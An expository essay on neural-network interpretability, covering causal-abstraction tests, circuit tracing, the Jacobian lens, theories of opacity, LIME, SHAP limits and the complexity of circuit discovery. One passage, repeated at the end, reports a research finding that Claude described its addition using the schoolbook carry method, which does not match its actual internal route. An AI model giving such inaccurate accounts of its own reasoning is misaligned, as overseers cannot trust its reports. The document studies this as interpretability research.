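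Identifying a single algorithm requires a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network, including a causal justification for whatever it leaves out, than in choosing the smallest circuit. Size did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject an algorithm because it needs one more unit than its rival. Méloux and colleagues concede that large models might not have the same problem, but say that someone would have to show why.

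### When the translation does the work

The freedom to transform a layer before the swap creates a more serious difficulty. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the transformation can be any reversible function, however complicated.

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer may lose information about the input. Every layer must have, for each possible answer, some pattern of activity that leads to it. The network must have enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables. The network must also solve the task. They admit that some of these assumptions can fail in theory but consider them roughly true in practice.

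In outline, such a result holds because a sufficiently complicated transformation can itself contain the algorithm. If a layer's activity identifies the input, the transformation can work out from that activity whatever the algorithm would have calculated and store the result as a separate quantity. After a swap, the reverse transformation can select a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The network could therefore be almost anything. Similarly, someone free to invent the codebook can decode any string of letters into any message of the same length.

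Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such transformations. They used the Pythia family of language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a complicated non-linear transformation, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights in 100% of swaps, although these models could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment extends the problem to models that the theorem does not cover.

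One remedy is to allow only linear transformations. When Sutter and colleagues did so with a Pythia model of 410 million parameters, the match was poor at first, improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A useful test should behave like this. But they could not justify the restriction formally, and the linear transformation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the transformation had learned part of the task. Other researchers have found evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear test could miss those features.

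Another remedy is to require the transformation to work on new cases. The non-linear transformation failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. This requirement seems the better one because it directly targets transformations that work by memorising, but it isn't sufficient alone, since the transformations did work on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers could also weigh a transformation's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

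So the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the swaps alone cannot confirm. Other kinds of evidence can support it. Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence about the addition network that agreed with each other, and none relied on a trained transformation. This agreement would be a strange coincidence if the network added in some other way.

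### How far researchers have got with large language models

Lindsey and colleagues attempted something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes their method, which replaces parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features influence which others and draw the result as a graph. They remove the less important connections, group related features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

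For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

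The model uses a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, arriving at a sum near 92. Another set handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it does not match the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate route. Researchers therefore cannot replace reverse engineering by asking the model how it works.

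The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It is active there because the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate, since they had found the feature in a quite different kind of problem.

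These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the discrepancy, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, but takes them as given. In some experiments on the original model, the predicted effect is bound to occur because of how the researchers carry out the intervention, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

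Their most consistent finding is that the model is very complicated, even on simple prompts. They write that its mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Chirimuuta would expect this of a model that handles something as varied as language. Claude's way of adding suggests that a model that has learned many other things can do even simple arithmetic in a roundabout way.

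The Jacobian lens is a newer method for finding what a model is ready to say, without tracing every step of its computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in activity would affect the model's last layer, at the current word and at later ones, and average the results over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix, J. They multiply the layer's activity by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activity tends, on average, to make the model say, either immediately or later.

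When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the word lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. This suggests that the model keeps track of its progress, which no one could learn from the text alone. But the lists do not identify the algorithm, because they may show that the model has registered being halfway without showing how it worked this out or what it does with the result.

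The lens also has the uniqueness problem in a new form. It assigns a direction to every item in the vocabulary, and there are more items than dimensions, so the same activity can be written as many different mixtures of these directions. In the superposition example, the directions A, B and C add up to zero, so A and 2A + B + C both give (1, 0). Gurnee and colleagues assume that only a few directions are active at a time, which favours A alone. They report experiments that support this assumption, but they call the exact limit on the number of active directions somewhat arbitrary.

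The J-space is the activity that a few of these directions can express. Most of the model's features lie outside it. Unless researchers extend the lens, it handles only concepts that match a single vocabulary item. Its lists are also largely unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model lost its more complex forms of reasoning but still interacted normally. Claude does not need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts, so the lens reveals little about how Claude does these things.

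## Which properties of networks and of training cause opacity

Researchers struggle to settle on one explanation even for networks with a handful of units. Writers have attributed this opacity to size, nonlinear functions and several other properties, often without checking whether the property is enough to cause opacity by itself. In 2024 Anders Søgaard checked whether each of five such properties is enough.

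Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it *training-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. A doctor can similarly justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

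### Søgaard's five properties

Deep networks are large and nonlinear. They are also continuous, since they compute with numbers that can take any value. They are instrumental in Boge's sense, because nobody gives their weights a meaning. Their training is incremental, adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples, so the result can depend on the order of the examples.

Søgaard tests whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a model that people already understand. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine simple probabilities estimated from the data. He does not test a property by removing it from a network, because a network with two sources of opacity would stay opaque after losing one.

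A model can be nonlinear or continuous and still be easy to follow. One of his trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is exclusive or with the outputs reversed, so it is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. A small naive Bayes classifier is continuous and just as easy to follow.

On instrumentality, Søgaard compares a hidden unit to mass, which is shorthand for volume times density. A decision tree would remain readable if one of its rules mentioned mass. This example is less convincing, because people already have the concept of mass but may have none for what a hidden unit combines. He also mentions clustering methods, which people usually consider transparent even though they sort data into groups that have no ready-made names.

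According to Søgaard, size causes inference-opacity. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, we can explain a classifier's favourable verdict by saying that the positive words outweigh the negative ones. Nobody could keep track of thousands of such words, or of a decision tree with a million rules. But size does not cause training-opacity, since each parameter in a huge naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic that anyone can calculate from the data.

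Training-opacity comes from incrementality. Suppose one example pulls a weight towards 1, another pulls it towards −1, and each update moves it halfway to its target. Starting from 0, the weight ends at −0.25 if the first example comes first and at 0.25 if it comes second. Someone who has the data but not the order cannot explain why the weight has its final value. Incrementality doesn't cause inference-opacity, because randomly chosen starting weights could by chance match a trained network's weights exactly, and the two networks would be equally hard to interpret even though only one was trained.

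### Does removing the property restore transparency?

Søgaard hypothesises that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he cannot prove that size is the only cause. Poole and Mackworth's network has 11 weights and takes some patience to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, provides a harder case in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Of these, ARC fully understands one with 10 weights and more or less understands one with 32. Despite substantial effort, it has not fully understood one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers.

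ARC sets a stricter standard than Søgaard. It wants an explanation that lets someone work out the network's accuracy at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. Someone could explain why a network gives its answers without being able to do this. But ARC's partial explanation also falls short of Søgaard's easier standard. It covers 5 of the 16 hidden units. Those 5 track quantities such as the largest number so far, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC also built a network by hand that solves the task with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it.

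Large size isn't always enough for opacity, either. The network that adds modulo 113 is far larger than any of ARC's, yet researchers can say why it gives its answers. Søgaard could reply that they understand a short summary of the network, and that this summary is itself a small model. He recommends such summaries, and compares their loss of accuracy to that of a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. But then a network is opaque because it lacks a higher-level description, as Beisbart suggests, and not because of its number of weights. Pruning can remove 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000.

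Nonlinearity also matters more than Søgaard's test suggests, because the test adds properties one at a time to small models. Nonlinearity does not make a small model opaque, but it can make a large one much harder to understand, as the decoder for 100 neurons illustrated.

Using the whole data set for every step removes incrementality, because there are then no batches and no order. In the example above, the two pulls would cancel and the weight would stay at 0. Yet *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that traditional theory cannot describe the course of even this kind of training. Incrementality may be sufficient for training-opacity, as Søgaard says, but it is not the only source. He also mentions ID5R, a method for building decision trees that takes in examples one at a time and always arrives at the same tree. Training-opacity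 seems to arise when the result depends on the path training took, and batches are only one cause of that dependence.

### What counts as inspection

Søgaard's definitions depend on what experts can say "upon inspection", but he does not specify how long they may take or which tools they may use. If inspection means reading the weights, the addition network is still inference-opaque to any expert who hasn't read about the analysis. If it includes months of experiments, nobody can say that a network is opaque until someone has tried hard to explain it. Søgaard also overstates the importance of size by appealing to the limits of short-term memory, which people routinely overcome with notes and diagrams.

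Søgaard departs from this standard when he compares networks with people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in a new patient with bushy eyebrows, neither she nor anyone else can tell whether the eyebrows influenced her. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people, since one could print out a network's computations and keep a record of its training. This easier access is a real advantage over doctors, but by his own definition a large network is still inference-opaque even with its computations printed out.

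### Learning opacity

Engineers could avoid some of what Søgaard calls training-opacity by recording the order of the training examples. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) ask what researchers would still not understand if they had the code, the data and every setting. They define *learning opacity* as a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training and of the resulting phenomena, such as how fast training settles or what kind of minimum it reaches. This is broader than training-opacity, which concerns only how the data determined the weights.

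Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature, such as the weather or populations of predators and prey. The weights correspond to the system's parts, the update rule to the law that governs them, and the training data to the environment. Complex systems are often sensitive to their starting state, contain feedback and depend on their surroundings. Stein and Raidl argue that training has all these properties and that each contributes to learning opacity.

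### Nearby starting points, different minima

A network with one weight is enough to show sensitivity to the starting point. Let the network add a weight w to its input x and square the result, so that its output is (x + w)². The only training example says that the answer for x = 0 is 1. The squared error is then (w² − 1)², which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1 and has a hump between them at w = 0. Its slope is 4w(w² − 1), so with a step size of 0.025, gradient descent gives

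new w = w + 0.1·w·(1 − w²)

| Steps | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 20 | 0.067 | −0.067 |
| 40 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| 60 | 0.965 | −0.965 |
| 80 | 1.000 | −1.000 |

Both runs end with almost no error on the training example, but they learn different functions. For x = 1, the two networks output 1.02 and 0.98 before training, and 4 and 0 afterwards. The difference cannot come from the data, since both runs used the same example at every step.

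The effect of a change also depends on its timing. Lowering the weight by 0.02 at the start of the first run makes that run identical to the second. Lowering it by 0.02 after 20 steps leaves it at 0.047, and the weight still ends at 1.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found a similar pattern in real image classifiers. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Near the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different minima, with a hump in the loss on the straight line between them. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering the hidden units to match the copies did not remove the hump. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better way of matching them might exist.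 A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training reduced the sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

Stein and Raidl's own evidence is less direct, because it compares strategies for choosing the starting weights rather than nearby sets of weights. They cite Glorot and Bengio, who found that some strategies leave many units *saturated*, which means the unit's function is nearly flat at its current value. The slopes are then close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. For one type of unit, the choice of strategy changed the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues found a task that a network failed to learn with one strategy but learned with another.

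Stein and Raidl conclude that this sensitivity limits *pragmatic understanding*, which includes being able to predict the characteristic results of training without running it. Such understanding is close to the intelligibility that Chirimuuta wants from models of the brain, but it concerns training. Stein and Raidl add that choosing starting weights is often guesswork.

This is too pessimistic about their own example, because He's work led to a rule that researchers can justify. If a unit outputs max(z, 0), where z is the weighted sum of its n inputs, and the starting weights have variance v, then z has a mean square n·v times that of the inputs. Replacing negative values with zero halves it. The signal therefore keeps its strength from layer to layer when n·v/2 = 1, which gives a variance of 2/n. With a variance of 1/n, the mean square would halve at every layer and shrink by a factor of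 about a billion over 30 layers. Researchers can predict this problem without training the network, but nobody can predict which of many good minima a particular set of starting weights will lead to.

### Feedback between the weights

Training changes each weight according to the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, and these are changing too. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, and be trained to output 1 for an input of 1. The slope of the squared error is 2(ab − 1)b for a, and 2(ab − 1)a for b. If a is 0.1 and b is 1, the slope for b is −0.18. One step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.28 and b to 1.018. The error shrinks, but the slope for b more than doubles in size, to −0.40, because a has grown.

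Stein and Raidl say that researchers have no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve during training, and suggest that feedback may be the reason. In nature, feedback often makes it impossible to write down a formula for a system's future state, so scientists resort to simulations that may be opaque themselves. Researchers who study networks can watch training directly instead of simulating it. But without a theory they have to generalise from experiments, with the usual risks, such as designing experiments that favour the result they hope for.

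This difficulty arises when feedback combines with nonlinearity, as it does when two weights multiply each other. Feedback alone is not enough. In this reference's first example of gradient descent, where a weight moves from −1 towards −2, the slope and the weight depend on each other. But each step reduces the remaining distance by 5%, so one can calculate the weight after a thousand steps without taking them.

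### Sensitivity to the training data

A network must be sensitive to its training data to learn different things from different examples, but the effects of this sensitivity are often hard to predict. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network's performance on new shapes depended on when they switched.

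In 2017, Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the change. After training on the altered image, their network changed its answers for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl infer that researchers sometimes cannot tell by looking at the data how training will go. That is true, but Koh and Liang made the alteration deliberately, so the case also suggests that people can sometimes calculate the effect of a change they cannot see.

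Stein and Raidl ask whether sensitivity to data also prevents unified explanations, since an explanation that holds for one data set might fail for another. They leave the question open because they know of no study that tests whether explanations of training still hold when the data or their order changes.

### Is some opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl argue that all three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would fundamentally change that learning. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that looking for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset, "might be a pipe dream".

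This argument infers too quickly that opacity is permanent because one of its sources is. Meteorologists cannot remove the atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances or forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but they can explain why summers are warmer than winters. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest describing training at a coarser level, and research on the *edge of stability* has done this with some success.

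It is puzzling that gradient descent works with the step sizes people use. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S, the *sharpness*, measures how steeply the loss curves. With step size η, each step turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than before. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200, and at a sharpness of 210 each step would land 10% further from the bottom than the last.

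In practice, the sharpness often rises past the limit during training, which one would expect to make training fail. The swings grow and the loss goes up for a while, but then the sharpness drops and the swings shrink again. Cohen and colleagues build on a 2023 explanation of this by Damian and others. Because the sharpness S depends on the weights, the term ½Sx² makes gradient descent push the weights towards places where S is lower. This push grows with the square of x, so it is negligible for small swings and strong for large ones. The explanation relies on the feedback that Stein and Raidl regard as an obstacle.

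When several directions are unstable at once, the exact path of the weights is complex and often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues average over the swings instead and obtain an equation for the smoothed path:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here ∇L and ∇S are the slopes of the loss and the sharpness with respect to the weights, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They find σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay at its limit. This version covers one unstable direction, and they extend it to any number of them. The resulting equations accurately predicted the long-term paths of various networks.

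The derivation is informal, the rise in sharpness that starts the process remains unexplained, and extending the equation to training in small batches is an open problem. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous-time model of the same regime. Despite these gaps, the results so far make "pipe dream" seem too strong. Stein and Raidl's claim is most plausible when applied to individual networks. A smoothed equation still needs starting weights, and it will take two nearby sets of weights to different minima if they lie on either side of a hump. Researchers may therefore come to understand the regularities of training well and still have to run it to find out where a particular network ends up.

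Stein and Raidl also say that the structure of learning causes learning opacity, not cognitive limitation. This is hard to reconcile with their use of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a person can foresee without exact calculation. The structure of training explains why foresight is difficult, but how much anyone can foresee still depends on the person.

### From the training to the learned function

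Stein and Raidl expect that understanding training would most likely help explain the learned function, since training produces it. Søgaard's argument about random starting weights seems to count against this, because if two identical networks are equally hard to read whatever their histories, their histories are not part of what makes them hard to read. But a network's history can still be useful evidence about what it has learned, just as knowing how a builder works can help someone find the pipes in a finished house.

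The edge of stability gives evidence of this kind. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 will not normally settle at a minimum with a sharpness well above 200, even if that minimum fits the training data perfectly. This narrows down which functions the network could have learned, but not which features of an image it uses. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) looks for a closer connection between the edge and what the network learns. It intervenes during training to test the effect of staying at the edge and concludes, as its title states, that this affects some parts of the data more than others.

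The best-understood case so far supports the opposite order. Researchers traced how the addition network learned only after they had identified the procedure it ended up using.

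## Explanations produced after training, and the limits on their accuracy

Reverse engineering a network can take months, but someone whose loan application was just rejected by one wants a reason sooner. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods run the model on altered inputs and summarise the results in a readable form, without examining the model's weights.

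### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods for explaining a trained model. LIME explains one output at a time and works with any model, because it requires access only to the model's outputs.

Suppose a program has classified a text. LIME first describes the text by the words it contains, even if the program itself works with quantities that no reader would recognise. (For an image, it uses patches of similar pixels.) It then deletes random selections of words to create many variants of the text, and runs the program on each. Every variant receives a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

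weight = exp(−D²/σ²)

A small σ means that only close variants count. Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula g that comes closest to the program's outputs f, by minimising the sum of

weight × (f − g)²

over all the variants. Only a few words may have a coefficient other than zero, so that the result stays readable. These coefficients are the explanation. For a diagnosis of flu, they might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue counted against.

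Such a list can reveal that a model is accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages left out of its training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

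### A good fit nearby and a bad one further away

The output of the exclusive-or network that counts its inputs equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, and then falls. To explain its output for (0.2, 0.3), one changes the values slightly instead of deleting words, as one would with text.

| x1 | x2 | Network's output | Weight if σ = 0.2 | Value of x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
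| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | about 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 |

The last sample has almost no weight, so the best linear formula is x1 + x2, to within a tiny rounding error. It matches all five nearby outputs. But for (0.9, 0.8) it gives 1.7 instead of 0.3. It also gets the direction wrong, because raising either input there lowers the output.

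The result also depends on σ. With the same six samples and σ = 2, the distant sample counts nearly as much as the others, and the coefficients become −0.28 for x1 and 0.09 for x2. The negative coefficient wrongly implies that raising x1 from 0.2 would lower the output. LIME normally uses thousands of samples, but someone still has to choose σ. The samples are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this randomness as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

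Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation can be faithful near one input without being faithful everywhere. They add that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The terms used in an explanation can also prevent it from being faithful. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour belongs to the whole image.

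### What kind of transparency LIME provides

Creel says LIME provides a type of functional transparency, although the original system never computes LIME's linear model. In her view, a list of symptoms is more useful to a doctor than a trace of the system's many small calculations. The list can also expose strange correlations, so a doctor could ask why a system treats toe injuries as evidence of myopia. Yet she calls LIME's output an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the program's true functioning.

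Her second description fits her definitions better, because functional transparency concerns the algorithm and LIME has access only to outputs. Given the same non-negative samples, LIME would return identical coefficients for the two networks that measure the distance between their inputs, even though the networks follow different procedures. LIME therefore gives some knowledge of the learned function near one input, which is closer to what Chirimuuta means by functional transparency.

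### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Many people want such explanations for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using interpretable models instead. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, and people could use it in the model's place. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore differ from it somewhere. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, Rudin concludes, people cannot trust them, and therefore cannot trust the model either.

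This argument applies to explanations of everything a model does, but it need not apply to local explanations. The formula x1 + x2 matches the exclusive-or network exactly when the inputs add up to between 0 and 1, yet it could not replace the network. The real danger with local explanations is that people may not know where they stop being accurate. The inference from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model is also questionable, and a reliabilist such as Durán would reject it.

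Rudin argues more convincingly that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well but misidentify the factors the model uses. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

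An explanation can match most of a program's outputs while citing information the program never uses. Suppose a program predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three earlier ones. Two groups are equally large, and 90% of one group but only 10% of the other have more than three arrests. A rule based only on group membership will agree with the program for 90% of people, although the program ignores group membership. One can find the mistake by changing a person's group, keeping the number of arrests the same, and checking that the output does not change. Outsiders cannot easily run this test on a program that its owner keeps secret.

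Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also objects to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output. In her example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the first map may think it explains why the network recognised a dog.

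Her alternative works well for some problems. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and according to Rudin, a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately. She says that simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. This doesn't conflict with Chirimuuta's trade-off, which concerns neurons under natural conditions. Rudin grants that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

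### Explanations as idealisations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that LIME's linear model computes a different function from the original model and sometimes produces different outputs. He argues that it can still give significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that misrepresent what they describe.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, it gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, gives 0.981. A student who knows only the simpler law still understands something about why heating the gas raises its pressure. But at half a litre, the simpler law gives 49 atmospheres and the corrected one about 39.

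Fleisher names three benefits of idealisations and finds all of them in LIME. Idealisations make a model simple enough to understand, show which factors make no important difference, and direct attention to the causal pattern that matters for the question. When LIME greys out the background of a photograph, for example, it treats the background's influence as zero. This may be strictly false, but it shows the user that the background hardly mattered.

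The comparison is weakest here because physicists know that molecules attract one another and roughly when they can ignore this attraction, while the user of an explanation often doesn't know what it leaves out or when the omission matters. At (0.5, 0.5), the exclusive-or network's output is 1, its highest value, and moving either input by 0.1 in either direction lowers it to 0.9. If the samples are spread evenly around this point, the best linear formula has a coefficient of zero for both inputs. A user would naturally conclude that neither input matters, although the output depends entirely on them.

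Fleisher can reply that this result is a mere distortion. He treats the three benefits only as evidence that a falsehood is an idealisation, and he also expects a good explanation model to succeed in other ways, such as by making accurate predictions. This reply is reasonable, but his argument then shows only that an inaccurate explanation can give understanding. Users still need a way to tell whether a particular explanation does.

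Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) addresses this problem of separating idealisation from deceptive explanation. She agrees with Fleisher that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth. She also notes other faults critics have found in current methods, which can disagree with one another and which people can manipulate. Calling the explanations idealisations does not answer either complaint.

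### Attributions that do no better than guessing

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two widely used alternatives to LIME. Both compare an input with a *baseline*, such as the training data as a whole or a black image, and divide the difference in the model's output among the input's features. Each feature's share is its *attribution*.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are *complete* and *linear*, two properties people often consider strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

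People often want to know how a model would respond if one feature changed a little. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help. A model with one feature is enough to show why an attribution may not answer this. Take an input of 1, a baseline of 0, and two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

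Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general limit on feature attribution methods. Suppose someone has two hypotheses about how a model behaves near an input when one feature changes, and chooses between them by looking only at that feature's attribution. The *sensitivity* of this test is the probability of choosing correctly when one hypothesis is true, and its *specificity* is the probability of choosing correctly when the other is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take each probability for the model that makes it lowest. For any complete and linear method, the two probabilities then add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

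The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the input and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains piecewise linear functions like A and B. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this last condition.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also mislead on average over a family of very simple models. If the model is axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, then for an input of 1 and certain baselines the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature or whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed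 about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on the images.

An attribution of zero is especially easy to misread as showing that an input has no effect. For the exclusive-or network with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each input an attribution of zero, although changing either input to 0 changes the answer. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of survival, but the theorem implies that this inference is unsafe.

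SHAP still correctly divides the difference between a model's output and the baseline according to its own rules, but the resulting attributions can mislead people who use them to answer a different question. For a linear model, the attributions do answer that question correctly, and for very small changes to the input, the slope of the output is always reliable. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete in the required sense, but LIME also failed some of the experiments.

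One can also find out how a model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity, provided its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

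### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers who search for circuits inside a network can sometimes check one candidate quickly, but even the digit network has far too many candidates to check them all.

In their 2025 paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the same type of network as the digit network. They proved that many of these problems are *intractable*, meaning that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory such as P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Many stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough. Some less demanding searches are tractable.

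These results concern the hardest cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is intractable in the same sense, yet people have found provably shortest routes through thousands of cities, because real maps are easier than the hardest cases. Trained networks may be easier too, and Nanda and colleagues found the procedure in the addition network. The results give a reason to doubt that one efficient method will find the best circuit in every network, but they do not show that any particular network is beyond analysis. Research on methods with guarantees continues, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, is about automated circuit discovery with such guarantees.

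More computing power would help researchers find more circuits, but it would not help someone who has only an attribution, because the attribution lacks the information they need. Finding a circuit also does not settle how to interpret it, as Méloux and colleagues showed.

### A language model's own account

A language model can also produce a written explanation of its answer, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is best treated as one more candidate explanation, because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 described the textbook method, which did not match what researchers found inside the model.

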